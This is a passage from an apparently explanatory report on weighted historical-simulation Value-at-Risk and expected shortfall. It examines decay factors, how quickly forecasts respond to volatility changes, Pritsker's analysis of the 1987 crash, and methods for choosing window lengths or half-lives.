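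Faster decay makes the problem worse. A λ of 0.94 puts 6% of the weight on the newest day, enough to fill even a 5% tail. Each of the latest 29 days has more than 1% of the weight, so the 1% VaR can never be smaller than the worst loss of those days. All older days together have only 17%. In effect, the 1% VaR is the worst loss of the last month or so, occasionally raised by a larger loss from further back.

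A month without a really bad day is common, so this VaR is often too low. If returns were independent and their distribution never changed, losses would exceed the uninterpolated 1% VaR on about 2.7% of days with λ = 0.94 and about 1.8% with λ = 0.97. Both rates are above 1% because there is too little data in the tail, not because of changing volatility, which this calculation excludes.

The value 0.94 was a reasonable choice for forecasting one-day volatility. According to the RiskMetrics Group handbook, the designers compared each day's variance forecast with the squared return that followed, and looked for the decay factor with the smallest average squared difference. The best value varied between 0.9 and 1 across series, and 0.94 did well on average. RiskMetrics then takes the tail from a normal distribution. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*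 still uses 0.94 in this way, and describes it as the widely used value.

Every return helps to estimate a variance, whereas a 1% quantile depends on the few returns near it. If returns are normal, the standard error of an estimated volatility is about 1/√(2 × n_eff) of its value, or 12% with the 32 effective observations that a λ of 0.94 gives. A normal VaR is a fixed multiple of volatility, so it has the same percentage error. Reading the 1% quantile directly from the same weights raises the error to 28%. Bringing it back to 12% would take about 166 effective observations, which means raising λ to about 0.988. Because market returns have fat tails, avoiding the normal assumption is often worth this slower decay.

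ActiveViam nevertheless uses a default λ of 0.94 for its weighted VaR and ES, although users can change it. Its documentation credits the algorithm to Boudoukh and colleagues, who used 0.98 in their example and 0.97 and 0.99 in their tests. *Coherent measurement of factor risks* gives 0.95 to 0.99 as the typical range for weighted historical simulation. Even 0.95 is low for a 1% VaR, since it puts 5% of the weight on the most recent day.

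### Losses larger than any on record

A VaR read from past returns cannot exceed the largest loss in the record, and neither can an ES, which is an average of losses in the record. If returns are independent and identically distributed, the chance that tomorrow's loss will be larger than all of the past N is 1/(N + 1). For a 250-day record this is 0.4%, four times the intended rate for a 0.1% VaR. A 0.1% VaR from such a record will therefore be too low on average, whatever the weights. Historical simulation has this limit, and Aichele and colleagues cite a 2024 European Banking Authority exercise in which 71% of the banks that reported their VaR method used it.

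Kernel smoothing replaces each past return with a small bell curve centred on it and adds up the curves in proportion to their weights. The resulting quantiles can lie outside the range of the data, which Akinshin considers a drawback but which makes smoothing attractive for risk forecasts. How far outside they can lie depends on the width of the curves, and he warns that the default widths in many statistical packages work poorly when the data are not normal. With normal curves, the tail also becomes negligible within a few widths of the largest loss, so smoothing is better at filling the gaps between past losses than at predicting a much larger one.

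Estimating losses larger than any on record requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Two of the six ES estimators that Aichele and colleagues compare assume that losses beyond the largest observed one follow a Pareto-type curve, on which very large losses become rarer only slowly. With the shape they use, these losses average 1.5 times the largest observed loss. For a 2.5% tail and 250 days, the largest observed loss then receives 29% or 30% of the ES weights, compared with 16% in the plain version.

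Those percentages are for weights rescaled to add up to 1. The two estimators' original weights add up to 1.17 and 1.08, so the ES could exceed the largest loss when the worst losses were close together. Aichele and colleagues rescale the weights so that adding a sum of cash to a portfolio lowers its measured risk by exactly that sum. This requirement is sensible, but it turns the estimate back into an average of past losses. In their simulations without overlap, putting more weight on the largest losses reduced the tendency to underestimate risk but made the estimates scatter more widely around the true value.

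A forecaster can instead fit a complete tail distribution, usually the generalised Pareto, to the worst losses and read VaR and ES from the fitted curve. Both estimates can then be well beyond any recorded loss. Aichele and colleagues note that the ES of two portfolios combined may also exceed the sum of their separate figures, as if diversification added risk. Fitting the tail also requires large losses. With λ = 0.94, the effective number of observations beyond the 1% VaR is about one third, so the fit has to include much milder losses and the estimates depend mostly on the assumed distribution.

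## How fast the forecast responds when risk changes

Giving recent observations more weight makes the tail of the forecast noisier, but the forecast should adjust sooner when risk changes. Sebastian and Gebbie call exponential decay "more responsive to changing risk" than a rolling window. Whether they are right depends on how quickly the weight shifts to new data and how much the VaR then changes.

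### A sudden change in volatility

Suppose volatility changed s trading days ago and has stayed at its new level since. The latest s observations, aged 0 to s − 1, come from the new distribution, and all older ones come from the old. In a rolling window each new observation has a weight of 1/N, so together they have a share of

s/N,

which reaches 100% when s = N. Under exponential decay with a long record, their weights add up to

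(1 − λ)(1 + λ + … + λ^(s−1)) = 1 − λ^s.

For a fair comparison, the rule N = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) matches a decay factor of 0.99 with a window of 199 days. Decay responds faster at first because it gives the newest day 1% of the weight, compared with 0.5% in the window. The gap is widest about 69 days after the change, or one half-life, when new data has half of the weight under decay and 35% in the window. The two shares are equal on about day 159, and by day 199 the window contains only new data. Decay still has 14% of its weight on old data then, and that share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. For any slow decay rate, the two shares become equal after about 80% of the window's length.

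These shares do not translate directly into VaR. Suppose returns are normal with an average of zero, and their standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2. If a is the share of weight on new data, the forecast is a mixture of two normal distributions, and the 1% VaR is the value v that solves

a × Φ(−v/2) + (1 − a) × Φ(−v) = 0.01,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The VaR starts at 2.33 and should jump to 4.65 immediately. If the standard deviation halves from 2 to 1 instead, a and 1 − a change places in the equation, and the VaR should fall from 4.65 to 2.33. The table gives the solutions for both cases, in multiples of the lower standard deviation. It ignores sampling noise, which would scatter real forecasts around these values.

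| Days since the change | New data: window | New data: decay | VaR after doubling: window | VaR after doubling: decay | VaR after halving: window | VaR after halving: decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 18% | 2.83 | 3.25 | 4.57 | 4.50 |
| 69 | 35% | 50% | 3.80 | 4.11 | 4.32 | 4.11 |
| 100 | 50% | 63% | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.10 | 3.85 |
| 159 | 80% | 80% | 4.48 | 4.48 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 199 | 100% | 86% | 4.65 | 4.54 | 2.33 | 3.02 |
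| Correct value | | | 4.65 | 4.65 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

Twenty days after volatility doubles, the VaR has risen 40% of the way to its correct value with exponential decay and 22% with the rolling window. Decay is better, but both forecasts are still too low. At these levels, losses would exceed the VaR on 5.2% of days with decay and 7.9% with the window, instead of the intended 1%.

VaR falls much more slowly than it rises. When old and new data have equal weight, VaR is about 4.1 whichever distribution came first. If risk has increased, VaR has by then made more than three-quarters of its rise from 2.33 to 4.65, but if risk has decreased, it has made less than a quarter of the fall. Turbulent days supply nearly all the large losses, since a loss of 4.1 standard deviations happens only about once in 50,000 calm days. VaR therefore rises once turbulent days have a modest share of the weight, and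 falls back only after they have lost nearly all of it.

Exponential decay never fully discards old data, and those data distort the VaR more after volatility falls than after it rises. On day 199, they leave the VaR only 2% too low if volatility has doubled but 30% too high if it has halved. After a doubling, decay takes about 80 days to come within 10% of the correct VaR, and the window takes about 110. After a halving, decay takes about 300 days and the window about 190. A bank that uses decay to free up capital quickly after a crisis may therefore wait longer than it would with the matching window.

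When a forecast responds slowly, its errors after risk rises and after risk falls can offset each other in a test. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy (2015), in *Filtered historical simulation Value-at-Risk models and their competitors*, simulated a position in crude oil and gasoil futures whose volatility rose by 50% and fell back 200 days later. Over 1,000 days, a correct 1% VaR should have about ten exceedances. Equally weighted historical simulation averaged 12.2 without the jump and 13.0 with it. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy conclude that the equally weighted model failed to capture the change, yet the jump added less than one exceedance on average. A likely reason is that VaR was too low while volatility was high and too high afterwards, so having too few exceedances in the second period offset the extra ones in the first.

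### When an extreme day leaves the window

A rolling-window forecast adjusts gradually to a lasting change in volatility because the window replaces one old observation a day. It can also change abruptly long after a few extreme losses, when those losses leave the window. Mercadier and Lardy (2023), in *Composite Value-at-Risk*, criticize equally weighted VaR for moving both too slowly and too sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both faults occur because each observation keeps its full weight until it leaves the window.

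A 250-day window might contain losses of 8%, 7% and 6% on three successive days, and no other loss above 2.5%. Each observation has a weight of 0.4%, so without interpolation the 1% VaR is the third-largest loss, 6%. If no other large loss arrives, the VaR stays at 6% until the 8% loss leaves the window. The third-largest loss is then at most 2.5%, so the VaR falls by more than half in one day, even if nothing happened in the market that day. A risk manager could easily mistake this drop for a fall in risk.

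Expected shortfall (ES) falls in smaller steps because it averages the tail. The worst 1% of 250 observations is 2.5 observations, so ES is 7.2% with all three losses in the window. It falls to 5.7% when the first leaves, 3.9% when the second leaves and about 2.4% when the third leaves, assuming the next-largest losses are just below 2.5%.

Under exponential decay the weights fall gradually, but the VaR can still drop suddenly. With λ = 0.99 and a long record, the same three losses start with a combined weight of just under 3%. Without interpolation, the VaR starts at 7% and falls to 6% on day 68, when the combined weight of the two largest losses falls below 1%. On day 109 the combined weight of all three falls below 1%, and the VaR drops from 6% to 2.5%. The half-weight interpolation in the original BRW method spreads this drop over several weeks, starting on about day 90. Much of the smoothness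 of the BRW forecast therefore comes from the interpolation rather than the decay.

Decay also lowers the VaR sooner than the window does, after five months instead of a year. This looks better if the danger has passed and worse if it has not. The forecaster fixed both delays in advance by choosing N or λ, so neither depends on the state of the market.

### The crash of October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, a share index of large American companies, lost about a fifth of its value. Pritsker uses the crash to compare three forecasts of the 1% VaR, all based on the latest 250 days. One weights the days equally, and the other two use the BRW method with λ = 0.99 and λ = 0.97.

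For an investor who owned the index, the equally weighted VaR barely changed the day after the crash. The crash became the worst return in the window, so the VaR, which was set by the third-worst return, moved to what had been the second-worst. That return happened to be very close to the old third-worst. A 20% loss therefore affected the forecast no more than a 6% loss would have if it had been the largest in the window. The BRW VaR, however, rose to the full size of the crash at both decay factors, because the newest day had more than 1% of the weight.

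Pritsker then looks at an investor with a short position, which gains when the index falls. The crash brought this investor a huge profit, but it was also strong evidence that the market had become riskier for everyone, because prices that can fall by a fifth in a day can also rebound violently. Yet neither BRW forecast for the short position rose.

The market rebounded immediately. On 20 October the short position lost more than its VaR, which raised the VaR for the next day. The loss on 21 October exceeded this higher VaR too, and the VaR rose again. The forecast responded promptly to each loss but gave the investor no warning of either, although the data already contained signs of the risk.

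This happens because the BRW method estimates the lower tail of the profit-and-loss distribution from losses alone. A large gain goes into the upper tail, where it affects the 1% quantile only by taking weight away from past losses. Pritsker points out a further problem for short positions in shares. Volatility usually rises more after share prices fall than after they rise, but a short position loses money when prices rise, so its BRW forecast increases after the move that is usually followed by the smaller rise in volatility.

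Using the 5% level instead of the 1% level did not help. A correct 5% VaR would have about one exceedance in the 21 trading days of October 1987. For the investor who owned the index, there were seven with equal weights, seven with λ = 0.99 and five with λ = 0.97. One new observation with 1% or 3% of the weight can fill the 1% tail, but the 5% forecast moves far only after several bad days.

Gurrola-Perez and Murphy note that reweighting cannot raise the VaR above the worst loss on record, so historical simulation stops responding if stress intensifies beyond that point. In 1987, the BRW forecast for the long position reached the right order of magnitude one day too late.

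### Rises in risk that the forecast misses

Pritsker proves that if today's loss does not exceed today's VaR, tomorrow's VaR cannot be higher than today's. This rule applies to both the BRW method and the equally weighted window, and it explains the short investor's experience.

Without interpolation, the VaR cannot move to a larger loss after a day whose return is not an exceedance. The returns strictly worse than the VaR have a combined weight below 1%, and today's return does not join them. Their weights stay the same in a rolling window or are multiplied by λ under exponential decay, and the oldest may leave the record. Their combined weight therefore remains below 1%, so tomorrow's VaR cannot be one of these returns.

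Pritsker considers the interpolated BRW method to have essentially the same properties, but a loss just below the VaR can be an exception. Suppose λ = 0.97 and the two worst returns are −5%, with a weight of 0.5%, and −3%, with a weight of 1.5%. The half-weight rule gives a 1% VaR of 3.33%. If the next day's loss is 3.3%, the large weight on the new return changes the interpolation and raises the VaR to about 3.86%. Gains and ordinary losses do not have this effect.

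If today's 1% VaR is exactly right, the chance of an exceedance is 1%, so under this rule there is a 99% chance that the VaR will not rise tomorrow. Whether this is a problem depends on how often risk really rises, and estimating that requires a model of volatility.

Pritsker uses GARCH(1,1), short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which is a standard description of volatility clustering. Each day's return is

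r_t = √h_t × u_t,

where h_t is that day's variance and u_t is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The next day's variance is

h_(t+1) = a₀ + a₁r_t² + b₁h_t.

The coefficient a₁ sets how strongly today's squared return affects tomorrow's variance, and b₁ sets how much of today's variance carries over. If a₁ + b₁ is below 1, the variance keeps returning to a long-run average of H = a₀/(1 − a₁ − b₁). Because the return is squared, a gain raises the variance as much as a loss of the same size.

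When today's variance is at its long-run average, the formula simplifies to

h_(t+1) = H + a₁(r_t² − H).

Variance therefore rises whenever the squared return is larger than H, that is, when the market moves by more than one standard deviation in either direction. A normal variable does so 31.7% of the time, so the VaR should rise on about 32% of days. At the 1% level, the historical forecast rises on at most 1% of days, so it misses a rise on about 31% of days. At the 5% level, it misses a rise on about 27% of days. Only about half of the misses at the 1% level come from gains, and the rest come from losses that are larger than one standard deviation but smaller than the VaR.

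Most of the missed rises are small. If a day's move is u standard deviations, the correct VaR changes by a factor of √(1 + a₁(u² − 1)). Pritsker estimated the model for ten currencies against the dollar, using daily data from 1973 to 1997. For the British pound, a₁ is 0.084, and the long-run standard deviation of 0.69% a day gives a 1% VaR of 1.61%. After a 2% move, up or down, the VaR should rise to 2.05%. The BRW estimate would respond to the move only if it was a loss.

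The average missed rise in one day is 3.8% of VaR for the yen, 5.5% for the pound and 12.6% for the Italian lira, with the yen the lowest and the lira the highest of the currencies. With the average value of a₁, there is a 4% chance each day of missing a rise of 15% or more. These figures apply to a forecast that was correct the day before. In practice, errors can build up when one miss follows another.

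Tests on market data support part of this account. Mercadier and Lardy compared methods on 41 share indices, currencies and commodities from 1997 to 2021, using 260-day records and λ = 0.98 for the BRW method. They measured how often an exceedance was followed by another the next day. If the forecast were always correct, this would happen after 1% of exceedances for a 1% VaR and after 5% for a 5% VaR.

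| Method | 1% VaR | 5% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| BRW, λ = 0.98 | 2.8% | 7.5% |

The BRW method performs much better than equal weighting, particularly at the 1% level, but this measure tests it on the day after an exceedance, when it responds best. The newest observation has 2% of the weight, so any exceedance immediately raises the 1% VaR to at least the size of that day's loss. The advantage is smaller at the 5% level because a single day doesn't have enough weight to fill the tail. The measure also leaves out days that follow a large gain or a loss just short of the VaR, which is when Pritsker's result predicts that BRW will respond poorly. Part of the gap also comes from the amount of data used, since λ = 0.98 gives an effective sample of about 98 observations, compared with 260 for equal weights.

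### Tracking a VaR that is known

With market data nobody knows the true VaR, so a test can only count exceedances. Pritsker avoided this by simulating 200 years of daily returns for each of nine currencies from the GARCH models he had fitted. He knew the simulated variance, and therefore the true VaR, on every day, so he could measure the forecast error directly. He left out the lira because the variance in its model grows without limit.

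He puts the average root mean squared error of the BRW forecasts at about 25% of true VaR. The table gives simple averages of his results across the nine currencies, and these averages are slightly higher. It also includes forecasts made by estimating variance with the weights and then multiplying the standard deviation by 2.33, as RiskMetrics does.

| Forecast of the 1% VaR | Error, as a share of true VaR | Correlation with true VaR | Correlation of daily changes |
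|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, equal weights | 33% | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| BRW, λ = 0.99 | 28% | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| BRW, λ = 0.97 | 27% | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Variance, equal weights | 33% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Variance, λ = 0.99 | 25% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Variance, λ = 0.97 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Exponential decay improves both variance-based and quantile-based forecasts. The BRW forecasts follow the level of true VaR much better than equally weighted historical simulation does, but their daily changes are only weakly correlated with changes in true VaR. That correlation is about 0.3, whereas almost the same weights produce a correlation of about 0.9 when they are used to estimate a variance. Most of the slow response therefore comes from estimating VaR as a tail quantile of past returns rather than from the weights.

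Faster decay also improves the variance forecast far more than the BRW forecast. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.97 cuts the variance forecast's error from 25% to 16%, but the BRW forecast's error only from 28% to 27%. This is probably because sampling noise affects a 1% quantile much more than a variance, so the BRW forecast's loss of precision offsets most of the benefit of responding faster.

The simulations favor the variance forecasts because the GARCH formula updates variance in nearly the same way as exponential decay, and because the simulated returns are normal, so multiplying by 2.33 is exactly right. Real returns have fat tails. Boudoukh and colleagues found on market data that their BRW method was more precise than RiskMetrics, which Pritsker calls puzzling given his own results. He attributes their finding to the normal assumption, which causes large enough errors on real data to make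 the BRW method look good by comparison. The table is good evidence of how the methods respond to changing volatility, but not of which one a bank should use.

Averages also don't show how long the errors last. Pritsker plots two simulated years for the pound. For about 50 trading days in a row, true VaR was between 40% and 100% above the equally weighted forecast. If returns are normal, this raises the daily chance of an exceedance from 1% to between 5% and 12%. The BRW forecast with λ = 0.97 did better, but it understated VaR by 20% or more during four spells of at least 25 trading days each. In one of them, true VaR rose to at least 70% above the forecast before the forecast reacted.

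Such spells are typical of the method. The correlation between errors on consecutive days is about 0.95 for all three historical forecasts. For errors 50 days apart, it is about 0.5 with equal weights but only about 0.1 for the BRW forecast with λ = 0.97. Over the full 200 years, losses exceeded the BRW forecasts on only 1.3% to 2% of days, depending on the currency and decay factor, so counting exceedances alone could easily miss the problem.

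For the pound, the equally weighted VaR was slightly more likely to be too high than too low, and the overstatements were much larger. This fits the slow fall in VaR after volatility halves. Pritsker notes that these overstatements can make the method look conservative, but on any day it still had a 10% chance of understating true VaR by more than 25%.

The pound's model also shows why a slow forecast can underestimate volatility and then overestimate it within a few months. In a GARCH model, the expected gap between the variance and its long-run average is multiplied by a₁ + b₁ each day. For the pound this factor is about 0.985, so the gap has a half-life of 47 days. A forecast with λ = 0.99 takes 69 days to move half its weight onto new data, and a 250-day window takes 125. By the time either forecast reflects most of a rise in volatility, much of the rise has usually reversed.

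### Is exponential decay more responsive?

The window length or decay rate affects the speed of response more than the choice between a window and decay. Twenty days after a change in volatility, a 66-day window has 30% of its weight on new data, compared with 18% under decay with λ = 0.99. If volatility has doubled, VaR has by then reached 3.7 times the old standard deviation under the window and 3.2 times under decay. The window responds faster because it uses a third as much data, which also makes its forecast noisier.

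Published comparisons often mix the effect of decaying weights with the effect of using less data. Pritsker, like Boudoukh and colleagues before him, compares an equally weighted 250-day window with decaying weights (λ = 0.99) over the same 250 days. Twenty days after a change, new data receive 20% of the weight under decay and 8% under equal weighting. But the decaying weights, cut off at 250 days, have an effective number of only 169 observations, and an equally weighted 169-day window would give new data 12%. About a third of the apparent advantage of decay therefore comes from using less data.

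Sebastian and Gebbie illustrate their claim with a 60-month window and a 24-month half-life, which are more closely matched. With a long enough history, decay would put 29% of its weight on new data a year after a change, compared with 20% for the window. Decay would give new data more weight than the window does for about the first three and a half years. After five years, the window would contain only new data, while decay would still put 18% of its weight on data from before the change. For a fund manager who reviews a portfolio every month, decay's faster early response probably matters more than its slower later adjustment.

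The claim also fits their use of the weights better than it fits VaR. They estimate average returns, volatilities and correlations. Every observation contributes to these estimates, so a large gain raises estimated volatility just as a large loss does. A VaR read from the weighted tail gets the full advantage of decay only after losses big enough to enter that tail. After a large gain, faster decay can even make the forecast worse, because it removes weight from past losses more quickly while the market is becoming more dangerous. Rescaling past returns to current volatility, which a later section explains, lets both gains and losses raise the VaR.

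## Choosing the window length or half-life

A short window or half-life bases the forecast on few observations, so chance has a large effect on it, while a long one relies on days when the market may have behaved differently. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between these two errors and says that most people make it by habit. Researchers who forecast risk often use 250 or 500 days, and some who study portfolios use five or ten years.

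The best window length or half-life depends on how fast the quantity being forecast changes. Exponential decay works better when the level wanders at random, and a rolling window works better after a large, sudden break with a known date. The two do equally well when the level follows a steady trend.

### A level that wanders at random

Suppose each observation is the sum of a level and independent noise with variance σ². Each day the level moves by a random step with mean zero and variance qσ², so q measures how much the level moves relative to the noise. The forecast for tomorrow is a weighted average of past observations.

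The excess error is the mean squared error beyond the unavoidable part due to tomorrow's own noise. It has two parts. Noise in the past observations contributes σ² times the sum of the squared weights, or σ² divided by the effective number of observations. The other part comes from steps that occurred after the older observations. If R(j) is the total weight on observations aged j or more, the step j days before tomorrow's enters the error multiplied by R(j), because those are the observations that came before it. This part therefore equals qσ² times the sum of all R(j)².

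In a rolling window, R(j) = 1 − j/N, and the squares add up to about N/3. Under exponential decay with a long record, R(j) = λ^j, and the squares add up to 1/(1 − λ²), or about 1/(2(1 − λ)) when λ is close to 1. In units of σ², the excess errors are approximately

window: 1/N + qN/3

decay: (1 − λ)/2 + q/(2(1 − λ)).

The general results of Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, lead to the same two expressions. Each is smallest when its two terms are equal, which gives

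N ≈ √(3/q) and 1 − λ ≈ √q.

At these settings, the excess error is 2√(q/3) ≈ 1.15√q for the window and √q for decay, so the best window has about 15% more excess error than the best decay rate.

In the rule for λ, √q is the standard deviation of a daily step divided by that of the noise. If q = 0.0001, a typical step is a hundredth of the size of the noise, and the best settings are λ ≈ 0.99 and N ≈ 173. The excess error is then 1% of the noise variance with decay and nearly 1.2% with the window. Once tomorrow's unavoidable noise is included, the total errors differ by only about 0.15%, so it would take an enormous record of real outcomes to tell which method forecasts better.

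No other set of weights does noticeably better than exponential decay here. In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derive the best weights of any shape for this model and show that they approach exponential decay as the record grows. They warn that the match can be poor when the record is short and λ is close to 1. The exact relation between q and λ is √q = (1 − λ)/√λ.

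The window length or half-life only needs to be roughly right. Setting it to twice or half its best value raises the excess error by 25%, while being off by a factor of four more than doubles it. Being off by a factor of 1.7 raises the excess error as much as using the best window instead of the best decay rate. Few forecasters know q well enough to be sure of coming that close, so setting the window length or half-life usually deserves more attention than choosing between a window and exponential decay.

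### A steady trend

Decay loses its advantage if the level moves in one direction. If the level rises by gσ every day, a weighted average lags behind tomorrow's level by gσ × (mean age + 1), with age in days. Under the earlier rule N = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ), a window and a decay rate have the same mean age and the same effective number of observations, so their errors are identical.

The best window in this case has N ≈ (2/g²)^(1/3). With g = 0.001, that is 126 days, and the best λ is about 0.984, which corresponds to a window of nearly the same length.

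*Rolling Window Selection for Out-of-Sample Forecasting with Time-Varying Parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) proves that the best window grows in proportion to T^(2/3) when the coefficients of a forecasting equation change smoothly over a record of T observations. The cube-root rule explains this result. If a given total change is spread over a longer record, the daily trend g is proportional to 1/T, and the formula gives the same power. For example, a record eight times as long needs a window four times as long.

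### From a level to a tail probability

The random-walk result also applies, approximately, to the probability of a return below a fixed threshold. If each past return is coded as 1 when it fell below the threshold and 0 otherwise, the weighted average of these values is the forecast probability. The level being tracked is the true probability p, and the noise variance is p(1 − p), so q is the variance of the daily change in p divided by p(1 − p).

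At p = 1%, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, ten times the probability. Then q = 0.0001 means that the true probability typically moves by 0.1 percentage points a day. The analogy is imperfect because a probability cannot fall below zero and the noise variance changes with p, so it works best for small movements around a stable level.

Few people have a view on how fast a tail probability drifts, but many have one on volatility. Suppose returns are normal and volatility changes by a random percentage each day, with a standard deviation of s. At the current 5% quantile, a 1% rise in volatility lifts the tail probability from 5% to 5.17%. At the 1% quantile, it lifts the probability from 1% to 1.06%. Dividing these sensitivities by the noise in the ones and zeros gives the best decay rates, and the same calculation for squared returns gives the best rate for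 a variance forecast:

| Quantity forecast | Best 1 − λ | Half-life compared with variance |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.41s | 1 |
| 5% quantile | 0.78s | 1.8 times as long |
| 1% quantile | 0.62s | 2.3 times as long |

A half-life tuned on variance is therefore too short for a quantile, even if volatility drifts at the same speed in both cases, because the ones and zeros record only which side of the threshold each return fell on. The quantile figures are, if anything, too favourable to fast decay, because they rely on the straight-line conversion from probability to return, which is unreliable with few observations.

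### After an abrupt break

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that if the level jumps once and then stays constant, starting the window on the day of the jump need not give the smallest error. Observations from before the jump bias the forecast but also reduce its noise, so including some of them reduces the error when the jump is small or when few observations have arrived since.

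Pesaran and colleagues go further and let the old observations have a smaller weight instead of all or none. With a single break of known date and size, the best weights form two flat steps. Each new observation gets

1 + MD²

times the weight of each old one, where M is the number of old observations and D is the size of the jump divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With 90 old observations, 10 new ones and D = 0.5, the ratio is 23.5. Each new observation has 7.2% of the weight and each old one 0.3%, but there are so many old ones that together they have 28%.

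The table applies their formulas to this record of 100 observations and adds the best possible exponential decay for comparison. It gives the excess error as a share of the noise variance.

| Weights | D = 0.5 | D = 1 | D = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on all 100 | 21% | 82% | 325% |
| New observations only | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Best window | 9.0% | 9.8% | 9.9% |
| Best exponential decay | 8.3% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
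| Best two-step weights | 7.2% | 9.1% | 9.8% |

For a large break, starting the window at the break is almost perfect, and even the best decay rate gives about 50% more error. For a small break, decay does better than any window because it can make some use of the old data without giving them full weight. These comparisons assume that the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. The best decay factor ten days after the break, between 0.78 and 0.89 depending on D, also discounts old data so quickly that it would make forecasts far too noisy a few months later.

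In practice, both the date and the size of a break are uncertain. Pesaran and colleagues found in simulations that when breaks were small relative to the noise, forecasts based on estimated break dates did worse than forecasts that did not estimate one. They found the same when forecasting the economic growth of nine industrial countries. They instead treat every possible date as equally likely and average the best weights over all of them. For a record of T observations, the weight at age k is then roughly proportional to ln(T/k), so it falls quickly at first and slowly later. With 100 observations, the newest gets 4.5% of the weight, one aged 10 gets 2.3%, and one aged 50 gets 0.7%. The forecaster does not have to choose a half-life, but the length of the record determines it, since the weight has halved by age √T.

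Many structural breaks are better ignored when forecasting. In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) designed a test for whether allowing for a break would improve the forecast, which is a stricter requirement than whether a break occurred. In a large set of macroeconomic series, they found far fewer breaks that mattered for forecasting than standard tests detect.

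### Letting the data set the speed

Since q, g and D are unknown, several methods choose the speed from the record itself. Giraitis and colleagues take a list of candidate window lengths or decay rates, calculate what each would have forecast on every past day using only earlier data, and select the one with the smallest average squared error. They prove that in a long record this choice forecasts about as well as the best fixed setting, whether the level is constant, trending, wandering or broken. (Judging quantile forecasts this way requires a different score, which the next section explains.)

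The method responds to a break with a delay. For a rolling window, Giraitis and colleagues estimate the delay at about √(3T)/D observations, where T is the length of the record used to judge the candidates and D is the size of the jump in noise standard deviations. With a record of 200 days and a jump of one standard deviation, the delay is about 24 days. With 1,000 days and a jump half as large, it is about 110. A long record slows the response because candidates that did well before the break still score well over the whole record. Judging them only on recent forecasts would shorten the delay. *Adaptive forecasting*, by Dalla, Giraitis and Kapetanios, provides software for the method that uses the latest 50 forecasts by default. That can be enough for a mean, but losses beyond the 1% VaR occur on average only once every 100 days.

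A short half-life can also give the lowest forecast error when nothing has drifted. Giraitis and colleagues simulated a series with a constant mean in which each day's noise included 70% of the previous day's. Exponential decay, with its rate chosen from the data, reduced the squared error by about a third compared with the plain average, while a rolling window brought no improvement. Decay helped because the last few observations were useful for predicting the next one, so the short half-life was not evidence of drift.

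Inoue and colleagues try to find the window that is best for the present instead of the one that was best on average over the past. They first test whether the coefficients of the forecasting equation are constant, and use the whole record if the test finds no change. Otherwise they fit a straight-line trend to the coefficients over a fairly long preliminary window to estimate their current values. Among shorter windows, they then choose the one whose ordinary estimate gives the forecast closest to the trend's. The trend estimate can stand in for the unknown true coefficients because it is less biased at the end of the record than a plain average. Unlike the method of Giraitis and colleagues, this one also covers forecasts several periods ahead.

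### Why rules for means can mislead about tails

These break and window rules minimise the squared error of a forecast mean, so, as Li and colleagues point out, they do not directly apply to VaR or expected shortfall. When volatility changes, the best choice for those measures can be the opposite of what the rules recommend.

If the mean stays constant and volatility doubles, Pesaran and colleagues' formula gives each old observation four times the weight of a new one, because the old observations are less noisy measurements of the same mean. Pesaran and Timmermann also list a rise in variance among the reasons to use more data from before a break. Favoring the old data is correct when estimating a mean, but it would badly understate VaR, because calm old returns would fill most of the distribution just after the market had become more volatile. Pesaran and Timmermann add that the estimate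 of the forecast's uncertainty should use the new variance, not an average of the old and new.

The multiple-break version fails for another reason. After two jumps in opposite directions, the best weights for a mean can be larger on an early regime than on the current one, because the biases then cancel. Some weights can even be negative, which is harmless in an average but makes no sense when the weights are scenario probabilities.

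The logic of the trade-off does carry over to tails if each return is coded as one when it falls beyond a threshold and zero otherwise. When volatility doubles, the average of these values changes, so older days correctly count as biased evidence.

### The RiskMetrics values and the forecast horizon

The best-known settings come from J.P. Morgan's 1996 *RiskMetrics Technical Document*, which recommends λ = 0.94 for volatility forecasts one day ahead and 0.97 for forecasts one month ahead. Both are daily decay factors, applied to daily returns. According to Araneda (2021), in *Asset volatility forecasting*, the designers chose both values by minimising average squared errors across many series.

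Araneda repeated the exercise for 22 large American shares from 2000 to 2020. He tried 99 values of λ, from 0.01 to 0.99, and compared the forecasts of all 253 variances and covariances with the values that followed.

| Horizon in trading days | Best λ | Half-life in trading days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 14 |
| 21 | 0.98 | 34 |

For one-day-ahead forecasts, he reports a best value of 0.89, but it was not significantly more accurate than 0.94. At the monthly horizon, 0.98 beat the RiskMetrics value of 0.97 by only 0.2% in squared error, and the difference was not statistically significant. The random-walk formula predicts such small differences near the best value. The ranking by horizon is more informative than the exact values, particularly because squared errors in variances depend heavily on a few crises, when variances are very large.

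The best λ probably changes with the horizon because volatility tends to return to a long-run average. Part of any unusual calm or turbulence today will fade before the month is over, so recent days are less informative about the whole month than about tomorrow, and the long-run average is more informative. If volatility followed a pure random walk, the best λ would be the same at every horizon, because no observation, old or new, would contain information about the additional steps between tomorrow and the end of the month.

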